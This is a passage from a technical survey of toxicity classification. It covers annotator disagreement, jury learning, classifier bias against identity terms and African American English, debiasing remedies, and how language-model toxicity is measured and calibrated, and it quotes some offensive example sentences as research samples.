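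Carelessness can't explain Sap and colleagues' results, though, because random errors wouldn't correlate with raters' answers to a questionnaire about racism. If raters differ systematically, taking a majority vote mainly selects the larger group's view rather than removing noise.

Zhang and colleagues surveyed earlier research and grouped the causes of disagreement under four headings: differences between raters, problems with the text of the comment, unclear instructions, and true randomness. They also propose a way to tell unwanted disagreement from the kind worth keeping. They count disagreement as noise if it would disappear when raters had more time, context or knowledge of the subject, and they attribute the rest to different beliefs. Showing Jigsaw's raters the conversation around each comment, for example, would probably have removed some of their disagreement.

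Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the test is hard to carry out because nobody can give raters unlimited time and context. *ToxiREX*, the set of Reddit threads in six languages, came closer than most. Three annotators recorded what each toxic comment implied, and Schouten and colleagues later had the English annotators review one another's answers and explain the differences. Some differences were errors, while others arose because several answers were right. For instance, one commenter wrote about both an earthquake in Turkey and the country's president, and the annotators described different implications. The rest were differences in interpretation, only some of which the annotators accepted as reasonable.

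The share of disagreement caused by error depended on the question. When annotators judged whether an implication was positive, negative or neutral, they agreed on 55 percent of comments, and simple errors explained the disagreement on another 21 percent. When they judged whether it concerned a situation, a quality or a behaviour, they agreed on only 38 percent. Errors explained the disagreement on 11 percent, and on 23 percent the different answers were all correct.

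These figures come from 47 comments chosen because the annotators already agreed on the basic questions, including whether the comment was potentially toxic, so they don't explain why people disagree about toxicity itself. Agreement on toxicity averaged 0.42 across the six languages, on a measure similar to alpha. The annotators also classified their own disagreements, and people may prefer to call a questionable answer a valid interpretation rather than an error.

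Even a perfect sorting would leave open whether some differences in belief should count as mistakes. Someone who denies that racial inequality exists may read the post about white history month carefully, with full context, and sincerely find nothing wrong with it. By Zhang and colleagues' test, this is a difference in belief and worth recording, but a developer who wants to protect Black users might reasonably see it as a mistake.

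The same difficulty appears with experts. In a 2016 study, Zeerak Waseem found that amateur raters labelled more items as hate speech than feminist and anti-racist activists did. Zhang et al. and Goyal et al. both describe the extra labels as wrong, which assumes that the activists were right. That may be a good assumption, but it rests on a view about whose judgement to trust, and we can't get that view from the votes alone.

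### Ways to keep the disagreement

The simplest remedy is to train the classifier on the mean itself, which researchers call a soft label, as Goyal and colleagues did. In the example with groups A and B, the comment would keep its mean of 0.32 or 0.68 instead of being labeled harmless or toxic.

A soft label shows that raters disagreed but not which raters. A score of 0.32 could mean that about a third of every group objected, or that almost everyone in a small group did. The score still depends on the mix of raters, and a developer who applies a threshold of 0.5 turns it into something close to a majority vote.

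In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) train one network that shares what it learns about language across all annotators but makes a separate prediction for each. It might predict, for instance, that annotators 1 and 4 would call a new comment toxic and that annotators 2, 3 and 5 would not. The developer can then see how divided the annotators are likely to be. If the system must either publish or hide the comment, the developer still has to combine the five predictions, and a majority vote would publish it.

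Predicting each annotator's labels separately takes a lot of computation when there are thousands of annotators. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) therefore groups annotators who tend to agree and models each group instead of each person. In its tests on several datasets, this worked better than majority voting or one model per annotator. Grouping people by how they label comments also fits the evidence that people within a demographic group disagree with each other. But a cluster has no obvious name, so a developer can know that the members of cluster 2 object to a comment without knowing whether they are the people it insults. Someone must also decide whether a cluster of 50 people should count for more than a cluster of five.

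Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, put that decision in front of the developer. Their system works in four steps:

1. A model learns from a comment's text, an annotator's group memberships and that annotator's past ratings how each individual would rate a new comment.
2. The developer fills the seats of a jury, usually 12, by choosing characteristics, such as six women and six men.
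3. The system repeatedly draws annotators who fit those seats, predicts their ratings, and averages them within each jury.
4. It returns the median result, along with how often differently drawn juries would have decided otherwise.

The system can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its decision. In the example with groups A and B, a jury of six from each has an expected mean of exactly 0.5, so replacing one A juror with a B juror is enough to change the label to toxic.

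The team trained the jury model on 107,620 social media comments, each with five ratings from a pool of 17,280 annotators. On a scale from 0 to 4, a standard classifier's predictions differed from individual annotators' ratings by 0.90 on average. Adding the annotator's demographic groups as input reduced the error only to 0.81, while also adding information about the individual reduced it to 0.61. This again suggests that people vary a great deal within demographic groups. The error fell most for Black annotators, from 1.12 with the standard classifier to 0.65 with the jury model.

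Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators from Discord, Reddit and similar platforms to design a jury of annotators for a fictional social network. When no one chooses a jury, the dataset's mix of annotators acts as one by default, and that mix was 74 percent white. The 16 juries that the team could analyse had, on average, 2.9 times as many non-white members as this default. Their verdicts differed from a standard classifier's on 14 percent of comments.

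Gordon and colleagues credit that 14 percent change to the greater diversity of the juries, but their comparison also changed the model. The jury model predicted averages more accurately even with the same mix of annotators, with an error of 0.27 instead of 0.41, so some of the change may come from better prediction. A fairer test would compare a diverse jury with a 74 percent white one using the same model.

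Jury learning makes the choice of jurors visible, but someone still has to choose them. The moderators mostly aimed for equal representation and often gave more seats to groups that the sample comments targeted. Twelve of the 18 moderators were white, and other people might have chosen differently. A platform could also pick a jury that would judge the comments it wants to keep as non-toxic. Gordon and colleagues argue that developers should take responsibility for the choice because otherwise they make it by accident. That is a good reason to publish a jury's composition, but it doesn't establish what the composition should be.

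### Language models as stand-in annotators

Recruiting enough people from every relevant group is slow and costly, so researchers have begun to ask whether language models can predict their answers. For ToxiREX, GPT-4o labelled a training set of 125,000 comments, while people labelled just under 3,000 for the test set. This saved a great deal of work, but the training labels come from a single model, so they don't capture the differences of interpretation that Schouten and colleagues found among their human annotators.

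A model could instead try to answer as members of a particular group would. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models simulate human behaviour, includes a larger DICES set of 990 conversations, rated by 173 people in India and the United States. In one, a person says they are fine, and the chatbot replies that they don't have to talk to it if they don't want to. The raters said whether they found such replies unsafe, and the benchmark records their country, age bracket, gender and education. A researcher can ask a model how Indian women would answer, for example, and compare its prediction with their actual answers.

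The human answers are a rough standard because the groups are small. Each question has about 72 responses, so dividing them by country and gender leaves about 18 people per group. If half of such a group says "unsafe", the standard error is roughly 12 percentage points, and a 95 percent confidence interval would extend further in each direction. A model whose prediction differs from a group's answers by 10 points on one conversation may still be right about the group, so its errors are informative only over many conversations. The data also leave out annotators' racial beliefs and political views, which were associated with large differences in ratings in Sap and colleagues' study.

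Predicting a group's average rating is also easier than predicting one person's. Dutta and colleagues trained a language model to imitate individual annotators, and planned to test it both on people whose ratings it had learned from and on new people. The second test is harder, and a model would have to pass it to stand in for annotators nobody has recruited. If it did, a developer could fill a jury with any group at almost no cost, but would still have to decide which groups to include and how many seats to give each.

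## Why classifiers misjudge text by and about minority groups

A toxicity classifier can misjudge a sentence even if annotators labelled every training comment correctly. Jigsaw's early models gave "I am a gay man" a high score, although annotators would presumably have called it harmless. The models had learned a real pattern in the training comments and applied it to a sentence where it doesn't hold. Other errors come from the labels themselves. Annotators label some harmless tweets in African-American English (AAE) as toxic, and a classifier trained on those labels learns to do the same.

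### How a group's name becomes evidence

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the high scores to word frequencies. Their classifier, built at Jigsaw, learned from 127,820 comments on Wikipedia's talk pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3 percent of the toxic comments but in only 0.5 percent of all comments. In a test set from the same source, 9.6 percent of comments were toxic. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines these figures:

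P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) / P("gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

A randomly chosen comment has about a 10 percent chance of being toxic, while a randomly chosen comment that contains "gay" has about a 58 percent chance. The same calculation gives very different results for other words. The last column is approximate because the published frequencies are rounded.

| Word | Share of toxic comments with the word | Share of all comments with the word | Chance that a comment with the word is toxic |
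|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| white | 0.9% | 0.7% | 12% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

The 58 percent toxicity rate for comments containing "gay" is correct as an average, but a classifier should adjust it based on the rest of the sentence. Dixon and colleagues' neural networks could in principle have learned that "gay" means one thing in an insult and another in "I am a gay man", but they had few examples to learn from. The frequencies imply that about 640 training comments contained "gay" and that only about 270 of those were harmless. A network that treats the word itself as a sign of toxicity will classify most of these comments correctly, so training does little to correct it. The networks do worse on short sentences, because toxic comments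 tend to be short and there are fewer other words to outweigh "gay".

Researchers who collect tweets by searching for words that often appear in abuse can unintentionally strengthen the association between a group and toxicity. A search designed to find hostility towards Muslims will mostly return hostile tweets that mention Muslims. Garg and colleagues point out that this shortcut for finding abuse of a vulnerable group creates a bias against that group.

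### How a dialect becomes evidence

One tweet in Founta and colleagues' dataset reads "Retweet if you fuck with this!!!!" In African American English (AAE), to fuck with something can mean to like it. The annotators, who saw neither the user's profile nor the surrounding conversation, labelled the tweet toxic. A classifier trained on enough labels like this one will treat the dialect's vocabulary and spelling as signs of abuse.

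Sap et al. (2019) found that features of African American English (AAE) correlated with toxicity ratings in several widely used hate-speech datasets. Classifiers trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in AAE or its author identified as African American. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five datasets of tweets and found racial bias in all of them.

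A difference in flagging rates doesn't prove bias, since one sample of tweets might contain more abuse than the other. Better evidence comes from a 2019 experiment by Sap, in which some annotators learned the likely dialect of a tweet before they judged it. They were significantly less likely than the other annotators to call tweets in African American English offensive. The tweets were the same, so their content can't explain the difference. Some annotators may still have become lenient because they didn't want to look prejudiced, rather than because they now understood the tweet.

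It is less clear that unfamiliarity with AAE is the main reason for the original labels. If it were, we would expect Black annotators to find AAE posts much less offensive than white annotators do. Sap and colleagues found no detectable difference between the two groups in their 2021 study of annotators' beliefs, although only five of the posts were in AAE. Some annotators who know the dialect well may object to swearing.

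Perspective also over-flags African American English, but nobody outside Jigsaw can trace the cause, which could be the annotators, their instructions or the choice of comments. Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw hasn't documented who its annotators were or how it chose the text they labelled.

### Measuring which way the errors go

Comparing false positive rates for different groups can measure bias, but those rates depend on the threshold, and Perspective's users choose different thresholds. A Jigsaw team avoided this problem by using AUC, the probability that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one. AUC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one.

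Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, divide a test set into comments that mention a particular group, the "subgroup", and all other comments, the "background". "Positive" means toxic and "negative" means harmless. They then calculate three AUCs:

- Subgroup AUC compares toxic and harmless comments that both mention the group.
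- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares toxic background comments with harmless comments that mention the group.
- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares harmless background comments with toxic comments that mention the group.

The eight comments below, with invented scores, show how the calculation works when the subgroup is comments that mention gay people.

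| Comment | Set | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks for fixing the table. | Background | Harmless | 0.05 |
| Your edit broke the links again. | Background | Harmless | 0.30 |
| Shut up and go away. | Background | Toxic | 0.60 |
| You are an idiot. | Background | Toxic | 0.80 |
| The article covers gay marriage in Spain. | Subgroup | Harmless | 0.40 |
| I am a gay man. | Subgroup | Harmless | 0.70 |
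| Gay men can't be trusted around children. | Subgroup | Toxic | 0.20 |
| Gay people are disgusting. | Subgroup | Toxic | 0.90 |

BPSN AUC compares each of the two toxic background comments with each of the two harmless subgroup comments. The toxic comment scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. In the fourth pair, "Shut up and go away" scores 0.60 and "I am a gay man" scores 0.70. Any threshold low enough to flag the toxic comment will also flag the harmless one, so a low BPSN AUC indicates a risk of false positives on comments about the group.

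BNSP AUC is also 0.75, but for the opposite reason. "Gay men can't be trusted around children" scores lower than the complaint about broken links. Any threshold that lets the complaint through will also miss the attack, so a low BNSP AUC indicates a risk of false negatives.

Subgroup AUC is only 0.5, because the attack without rude words scores lower than both harmless comments about gay people. AUC is 1 for the background comments alone and 0.75 for all eight comments. The overall figure doesn't show that every wrongly ordered pair includes a comment about gay people.

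Borkan and colleagues applied the metrics to Perspective's first toxicity model and to its sixth version, which Jigsaw had trained to reduce the bias. They used 77,000 artificial sentences covering 50 identity terms. Half the sentences were harmless, such as "I am a gay person, ask me anything", and half were toxic, such as "I hate all gay". For each term, the sentences with the other terms served as the background. Each cell below gives the first model's result and then the sixth's.

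| Term | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.98, 1.0 | 0.43, 0.91 | 1.0, 1.0 |
| gay | 0.98, 1.0 | 0.57, 0.84 | 1.0, 1.0 |
| lesbian | 0.99, 1.0 | 0.67, 0.98 | 1.0, 1.0 |
| transgender | 0.99, 1.0 | 0.93, 0.99 | 0.98, 1.0 |
| straight | 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0, 1.0 | 0.94, 0.98 |

The first model separated sentences like "I hate all gay" from harmless sentences about gay people, with a subgroup AUC of 0.98. However, it scored the harmless sentences about as high as attacks on other groups. A site could have fixed most of these errors by setting a higher threshold for sentences that contain "gay", but not by using one threshold for all sentences. For "homosexual", the BPSN AUC was below 0.5, so a harmless sentence with that word usually scored higher than a toxic sentence about someone else.

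### Reclaimed slurs and friendly insults

Members of minority groups also use hostile words with each other. *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021) draws on research into "mock impoliteness", the friendly insults that some LGBTQ people exchange to cope with hostility. The researchers ran Perspective on tweets by prominent American drag queens and found that a significant number of the drag queens' accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

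Perspective may have scored the drag queens' joking insults too high, scored white nationalist ideas too low because they were politely worded, or both. Comparing whole accounts can't show which error produced this result, but it does show that ranking accounts by toxicity score is a poor way to find people who are dangerous to a minority.

The pattern may extend to other people whose writing is rare in the training data. USC Viterbi's *Flagged for Being Queer* (2024) describes research in which tweets from less represented gender groups scored higher for toxicity. Classifiers were more likely to misjudge tweets by non-binary users as toxic. The researchers suspect that the classifiers mistake words common in queer communities for abuse.

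HateCheck, a test suite that Paul Röttger and others published in 2021, gives more direct evidence because it contains hateful and harmless sentences that share a word, such as the hateful "That's only natural for a queer like you" and the harmless "We fought hard for queer rights." Röttger's team tested two neural networks and two commercial services, one of them Perspective. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reports that the four systems were right only about 18 to 40 percent of the time on harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs, and that the commercial services did worst. The four systems handled harmless swearing, such as "That's a great fucking idea", almost perfectly.

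Sabadin and colleagues attribute the contrast to the training data, in which harmless swearing is common and affectionate use of slurs is rare. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) report results that fit this explanation. They trained a classifier on Founta and colleagues' tweets and tested it on 553 others containing slurs or similar terms for minorities. The error rates suggest that only 14 of these tweets were labelled harmless, and that the classifier flagged 12 of them. Fourteen tweets are too few for a reliable error rate, but the small number also shows how few harmless uses the classifier had to learn from.

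Unlike the systems in HateCheck, the same classifier did badly on harmless swearing, flagging 65 percent of the tweets that contained swear words but were labeled harmless. The most likely reason is that Founta and colleagues' definition of abuse mentions profanity, whereas HateCheck's labels cover only whether a sentence is hateful.

### Hate without slurs

Classifiers also miss hostility expressed in ordinary words, as one did with the tweet about Anglo-Saxon Protestants. Zhou and colleagues tested their models on 3,000 human-written sentences. The 300 toxic ones, such as "Cheese is made by french people who smell," contained almost no swear words. None of the models did well, though those trained to pay less attention to swear words did better than the original model.

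ToxiGen, a large dataset from 2022, addresses the shortage of such examples. It contains hateful and harmless statements about 13 minority groups, generated by the language model GPT-3, nearly all without slurs or swear words. Both kinds of statement name the groups and very few contain profanity, so a classifier can't rely on group names or profanity to tell them apart.

Commercial services have the same weakness. Hartmann and colleagues, citing their own 2025 audit of such services, report that Perspective under-detects hate against marginalised groups. They also cite a 2022 study in which it recognised antisemitism only at a very basic level, and a 2024 study in which it labelled replies arguing against hate as hateful. A post that quotes an antisemitic insult to condemn it can therefore get a higher toxicity score than one that politely argues for excluding Jews.

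Lowering the threshold to catch more toxic comments also flags more harmless ones. Among the eight comments above, catching "Gay men can't be trusted around children" requires a threshold below 0.20. That threshold would also flag three of the four harmless comments, including both that mention gay people.

Sabadin and colleagues argue that over-flagging and missed hate both occur because classifiers judge how a message looks instead of what it does. They admit that the evidence for the two errors comes mostly from different populations. Researchers have documented over-flagging of dialect mainly in varieties of English, and missed abuse mainly in languages with little training data. The shared cause is therefore an inference, though the HateCheck and Zhou results support it for English.

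### Adding harmless examples

If a classifier associates "gay" with toxicity because too few harmless comments contain the word, the obvious remedy is to add more harmless text that does. Dixon and colleagues took text from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed was harmless, and found that 99.5 percent of the 1,000 examples they checked were. For each affected identity term, they added enough text to bring the share of toxic comments among those containing the term down to the share in the whole dataset, treating short and long comments separately. By the frequencies above, "gay" alone would have needed roughly 3,200 additions if comment length were ignored. The total for all terms was 4,620.

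The team measured the effect by adding up how far each term's false positive rate was from the overall rate. The sum fell by 29 percent, from 74.13 to 52.94. Adding 4,620 random pieces of Wikipedia text instead raised it slightly, to 77.72, so the improvement came from the choice of text and not just its quantity. Performance on ordinary comments hardly changed, with an AUC of 0.960 before and 0.959 after.

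However, about 71 percent of the measured difference remained. The remedy can also help only with words that someone has listed in advance, which Dixon and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

Jigsaw used the same method for Perspective's sixth version, and the BPSN AUC for "gay" rose from 0.57 to 0.84. Harmless sentences with "gay" now scored low enough for most attacks on other groups to rank above them. But another of Borkan and colleagues' metrics barely improved. In the first version, a harmless sentence with "gay" outscored a random harmless sentence with another identity term about 98 percent of the time, and in the sixth it still did so about 97 percent of the time.

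The artificial sentences also couldn't show whether teaching a classifier that "gay" is usually harmless lowers its scores for politely worded attacks on gay people. The BNSP AUC stayed at 1.0, but the toxic test sentences were as blunt as "I hate all gay", so a classifier could recognise them from "hate" alone.

The results on real comments were less favourable. Borkan and colleagues asked crowd workers which identities appeared in 450,000 comments from Civil Comments. About 11,000 were about homosexual people, and 28 percent of those were toxic, compared with 8 percent of the full dataset. The sixth version of Perspective improved mostly on comments shorter than 100 characters, where the bias had been strongest and Jigsaw had added the most text. Its results changed little across comments of all lengths. Results for comments about Black and Asian people didn't improve even on short comments,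 and Jigsaw had added no harmless text about those groups.

### Changing the training or the labels

Adding harmless text is harder for dialect because the bias is partly in the labels. Zhou and colleagues compared three other remedies on the tweet dataset from Founta and colleagues.

The first method changes how the classifier learns. The main classifier trains alongside a simple model that predicts the label from the tweet's dialect alone. The main classifier gains little from learning what the simple model already predicts, so it should rely on other features of the text. After training, the researchers discard the simple model.

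Another remedy is to train only on the third of the tweets that are hardest to classify, on the theory that easy examples lead classifiers to learn shortcuts, such as treating any swear word as toxic.

Relabelling is meant to correct the data itself. Researchers used GPT-3 to translate African American English tweets labelled toxic into White-aligned English, the variety statistically associated with white American writers. "Retweet if you fuck with this!!!!" became "Retweet if you like this!" If a classifier rated the translation harmless, the researchers changed the original tweet's label to harmless. They relabelled 954 of 8,260 tweets, or 12 percent.

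Zhou and colleagues measured how often each classifier flagged tweets in African American English that were labeled harmless. They also ran the classifiers on 12,000 tweets from people who had stated their race.

| Training method | Harmless AAE tweets flagged | Tweets by white authors flagged | Tweets by African American authors flagged | Ratio between the authors' rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.8% | 7.2% | 12.6% | 1.74 |
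| Training against dialect | 16.1% | 7.5% | 12.6% | 1.67 |
| Hardest third of the data | 13.7% | 6.4% | 11.7% | 1.84 |
| Relabelled tweets | 12.7% | 6.9% | 10.6% | 1.53 |

Training the classifier not to rely on dialect barely helped. Keeping only the hardest third of the training examples reduced false positives on AAE tweets, but flagging fell by about the same amount for both groups, which left the gap between them at 5.3 percentage points. Only relabelling narrowed the gap noticeably, from 5.4 points to 3.7, or about two thirds of its original size. Some of the gap may not be error, because these 12,000 tweets had no toxicity labels and the comparison assumes that both groups write equally toxic tweets.

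A similar attempt to stop classifiers from relying on swear words had a clearer effect. False positives on harmless swearing fell from 65 percent to 44 percent, but overall accuracy also fell, from 94 percent to 90 percent, and false positives on tweets that merely named a minority rose from about 10 percent to 14 percent. When training discourages a classifier from using one shortcut, it may rely more on another.

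The drop in accuracy is hard to interpret because the same annotators labeled the training and test data. Part of the drop may come from tweets that those annotators wrongly labeled toxic and the classifier correctly did not flag.

Relabelling has its own weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues checked 50 of the changed labels and agreed with 84 percent, so about one in six may have been wrong. GPT-3 sometimes removed a swear word along with the dialect, which could make a hostile tweet look harmless. The team strongly warns against using the method in practice and recommends recruiting AAE speakers to label the tweets.

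### Whether newer classifiers still do it

Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative to Perspective, was trained on Jigsaw's contest datasets. Its documentation warns that the model tends to score profanity as toxic regardless of the author's tone or intent, which can bias it against vulnerable minorities.

In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, an earlier classifier from the same developers, on 10,000 tweets in African American English (AAE) and 10,000 in standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.279 for AAE and 0.148 for standard English. "That Muslim guy is pointing a gun at that lady" scored 0.90, and the same sentence about a Christian scored 0.68, so a threshold of 0.7 flags only the first.

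The sentence pair is clearer evidence of error than the averages, because its two sentences differ by only one word. The averages are weak evidence, since the dialect labels were a model's predictions and Ghimire assumed that all 20,000 tweets were harmless. The median score for AAE was only about 0.05, so a minority of high-scoring tweets must have pulled the average up, and some of those may have been abusive. Ghimire also didn't test Detoxify's newer models.

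In October 2026, Sabadin and colleagues reported a broader test of five open systems in eleven languages. The systems ranged from a keyword list to two recent guard models, which are language models trained to apply a written content policy. The researchers measured how well each system ranked harmful messages above similar-looking harmless ones, and compared the result with the accuracy of individual native speakers. The systems did worse than the speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. The more capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet, so the gap between the best-served and worst-served languages grew.

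Two of the paper's three authors work for Tuteliq, a moderation company, and they favour systems that classify messages by what they do rather than how they are worded. Their experiment tests only whether existing systems fall short, and they say the data needed to test their preferred alternative doesn't exist yet. They also found that if researchers report only false positives, the language a system handles worst can appear to be the one it treats most fairly. A classifier that recognises almost no abuse in a language will rarely flag harmless sentences in it, but it will also give speakers of that language almost no protection.

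## How a language model's toxicity is measured

A language model can write something different each time it runs, so a single text is weak evidence of how toxic the model is. Researchers have to choose what the model should write about and how many times to run it, then combine the classifier's scores into one number. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) set out the procedure that most researchers have since followed.

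### How RealToxicityPrompts works

The benchmark imitates autocomplete. Its sentences come from OpenWebText, a collection of English web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Gehman and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They scored the sentences with Perspective and drew 25,000 from each quarter of the scale, from 0–0.25 up to 0.75–1.
2. They cut each sentence in half and kept the first half as the prompt, which averages about 12 tokens (words or pieces of words).
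3. They scored the prompts separately and called a prompt toxic if it reached 0.5. This gave 21,744 toxic prompts and 77,272 non-toxic ones.
4. They had each model write 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for every prompt, with some randomness in the choice of words so that the continuations differ.
5. They scored each continuation without its prompt.

Half of the sentences drawn in the first step score at least 0.5, compared with 2.1 percent of documents in OpenWebText. The team needed this higher share to have enough toxic sentences to study, but the results don't show how often a model would write toxic text in ordinary use.

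The sampling also affects the harmless prompts. If a whole sentence scores 0.9 and its first half scores 0.1, the abuse is probably in the second half. Many harmless prompts are therefore the openings of sentences that a person finished offensively. *GLaM* (2021), which describes a Google language model, attributes the fairly high toxicity of the human continuations to this sampling. A model may therefore appear less toxic than people on these prompts only because the sampling selected unusually toxic human continuations.

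For 327 prompts, every model in the study, original or modified, produced at least one continuation that scored 0.9 for toxicity. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves, while others ended in an opening quotation mark or a phrase like "full of".

### Three ways to combine the scores

Suppose there are N prompts and k continuations of each, and s(i, j) is the score of continuation j of prompt i. Researchers commonly report three figures:

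- Expected maximum toxicity = the average over all N prompts of the highest score among s(i, 1), …, s(i, k)
- Toxicity probability = (number of prompts with at least one s(i, j) ≥ 0.5) / N
- Toxic fraction = (number of continuations with s(i, j) ≥ 0.5) / (N × k)

For example, a model might generate three continuations for each of two prompts. The first prompt's continuations score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, and the second's score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4. The expected maximum toxicity is the average of each prompt's highest score, (0.9 + 0.4)/2 = 0.65. One of the two prompts has a flagged continuation, so the toxicity probability is 0.5. One of the six continuations is flagged, so the toxic fraction is 0.17.

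Gehman and colleagues measured expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability for five models, including OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3. On non-toxic prompts, GPT-3 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.52 and a toxicity probability of 0.50, meaning that half of these prompts led to at least one flagged continuation in 25 tries. On toxic prompts, the probability was 0.87. Another model, CTRL, had a probability of 0.44 on non-toxic prompts even when set to write in the style of Wikipedia.

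The paper presents expected maximum toxicity as a measure of how toxic the worst continuations are, but Perspective's score doesn't measure severity, as Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) also note in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. The highest of the 25 scores belongs to the continuation that Perspective rates most likely to be toxic. That continuation may be a crude insult, while a politely worded racist claim among the other 24 goes unnoticed.

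### Why the number of continuations matters

If a share p of a model's continuations is flagged, and every prompt carries the same risk, the chance that a prompt yields at least one flagged continuation in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Share of continuations flagged | 5 tries per prompt | 25 tries per prompt | 100 tries per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 40% | 87% |
| 0.2% | 1% | 5% | 18% |

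The same model can have a toxicity probability of 10 percent or 87 percent, depending on how many texts it generates. Expected maximum toxicity also rises with more texts. When GPT-2 generated text without a prompt, its expected maximum toxicity was 0.44 over 25 texts and 0.65 over 100. Generating more texts makes toxic fraction more precise without pushing it up.

Toxicity probability also responds unevenly to reductions in the flagged share. Cutting the share from 2 percent to 0.2 percent lowers toxicity probability from 40 percent to 5 percent. Cutting it from 20 percent to 10 percent removes far more flagged text but lowers toxicity probability only from 99.6 percent to 93 percent.

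Because real prompts vary widely in risk, a model's toxicity probability is a poor guide to the share of its continuations that are flagged. GPT-2's toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts was 48 percent. If every prompt were equally risky, about 2.6 percent of its continuations would be flagged. If GPT-2 instead produced a flagged continuation every time on 48 percent of the prompts and never on the others, the share would be 48 percent. The true share must lie between these two values, and its size would matter a great deal to a user of an autocomplete tool.

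Comparing methods on unequal numbers of continuations per prompt can even reverse the result. Gehman and colleagues took only ten continuations per prompt for PPLM, a method of steering a model as it writes, because each one took 14 seconds instead of 0.2. PPLM's toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts was 17 percent. The best of the other methods, further training on text with low toxicity scores, got 23 percent with 25 continuations. With 25, PPLM would have scored between 17 and 37 percent, depending on how evenly the risk was spread over the prompts. Its apparent lead may therefore come from having fewer continuations.

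The classifier's mistakes accumulate too. Suppose a model never writes anything toxic, and the classifier wrongly flags 1 harmless continuation in 100. With 25 continuations per prompt, the model's measured toxicity probability would be 22 percent.

Welbl and colleagues found that the procedure itself causes some of these mistakes. Stopping after exactly 20 tokens can cut a word short, which makes a harmless word that begins with "ass" look like a rude one. They also found that 20 tokens can be too little context to judge a text. The overall results were similar when they used longer samples and removed incomplete sentences at the end, so this flaw probably didn't affect which models ranked best.

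### What a score of 0.7 means

Welbl and colleagues call Perspective's scores calibrated, which would mean that about 70 percent of texts with a score of 0.7 are toxic. Gehman and colleagues also treat the score as a probability, because Jigsaw adjusts it with isotonic regression. This method uses labelled texts to convert a classifier's raw output into the share of texts at each level that are toxic, without reordering the texts. But Hartmann and colleagues deny that the scores correspond to any real-world quantity, because half the texts in Jigsaw's reference set are toxic.

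These statements are compatible, because a score is always calibrated for a particular collection of texts. For a score s in a new collection where a share b of the texts is toxic, Bayes' rule gives

odds that the text is toxic = s/(1 − s) × b/(1 − b).

If a text scores 0.7 in a collection where 4 percent of texts are toxic, the odds that it is toxic are 2.33 × 0.042 = 0.097, or a probability of about 9 percent.

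| Score | Half of texts toxic | 20% toxic | 4% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 20% | 4% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 37% | 9% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 69% | 27% |

In the last column, a text needs a score of 0.96 to have an even chance of being toxic. The calculation assumes that toxic texts get the same range of scores in the new collection as in Jigsaw's set, and that harmless texts do too. This assumption is doubtful for text written by language models, because Perspective was trained on people's comments, not machine-written fragments. In a small check, Gehman and colleagues' own judgements agreed with Perspective 88 percent of the time on web documents but 80 percent on GPT-2's text.

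Tests on real messages also suggest that the raw scores are too high. For *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020) collected 8.93 million tweets that mentioned or replied to candidates in Britain's 2017 general election. They picked 1,000 tweets spread evenly over Perspective's scale, and five trained annotators labelled each one. At a score of about 0.7, the estimated probability that most annotators would call a tweet toxic was only about 0.2. The formula above gives about the same probability if roughly 10 percent of all the tweets were toxic. Differences between tweets and the comments in Jigsaw's data, or between the two sets of annotators, could also have contributed.

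A researcher can recalibrate a classifier for a particular collection of texts by labelling a sample and using it to fit a new conversion from scores to probabilities. Vidgen and colleagues did this with 80 percent of their labelled tweets and tested it on the rest. The average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual label fell from 0.25 to 0.06. Recalibration lets a researcher estimate how many texts are toxic by adding up the probabilities. For example, 50 tweets with a probability of 0.2 each should contain about ten toxic ones. It doesn't help the classifier tell toxic tweets from harmless ones, because the tweets stay in essentially the same order when ranked by score.

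The classifier's calibration matters more as the language model becomes less toxic. For example, a classifier might catch 90 percent of toxic continuations and wrongly flag 1 percent of harmless ones. If 4 percent of the model's continuations are toxic, the classifier flags about 46 in every 1,000, and 10 of those are harmless. If the developer cuts the toxic share to 0.4 percent, the classifier flags about 14 in every 1,000, and 10 of those are harmless. The toxic share has fallen by 90 percent, but the flagged share has fallen by only 70 percent. Training the model to lower the flagged share further would mainly teach it to avoid harmless text that the classifier wrongly flags.

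### Where to put the threshold

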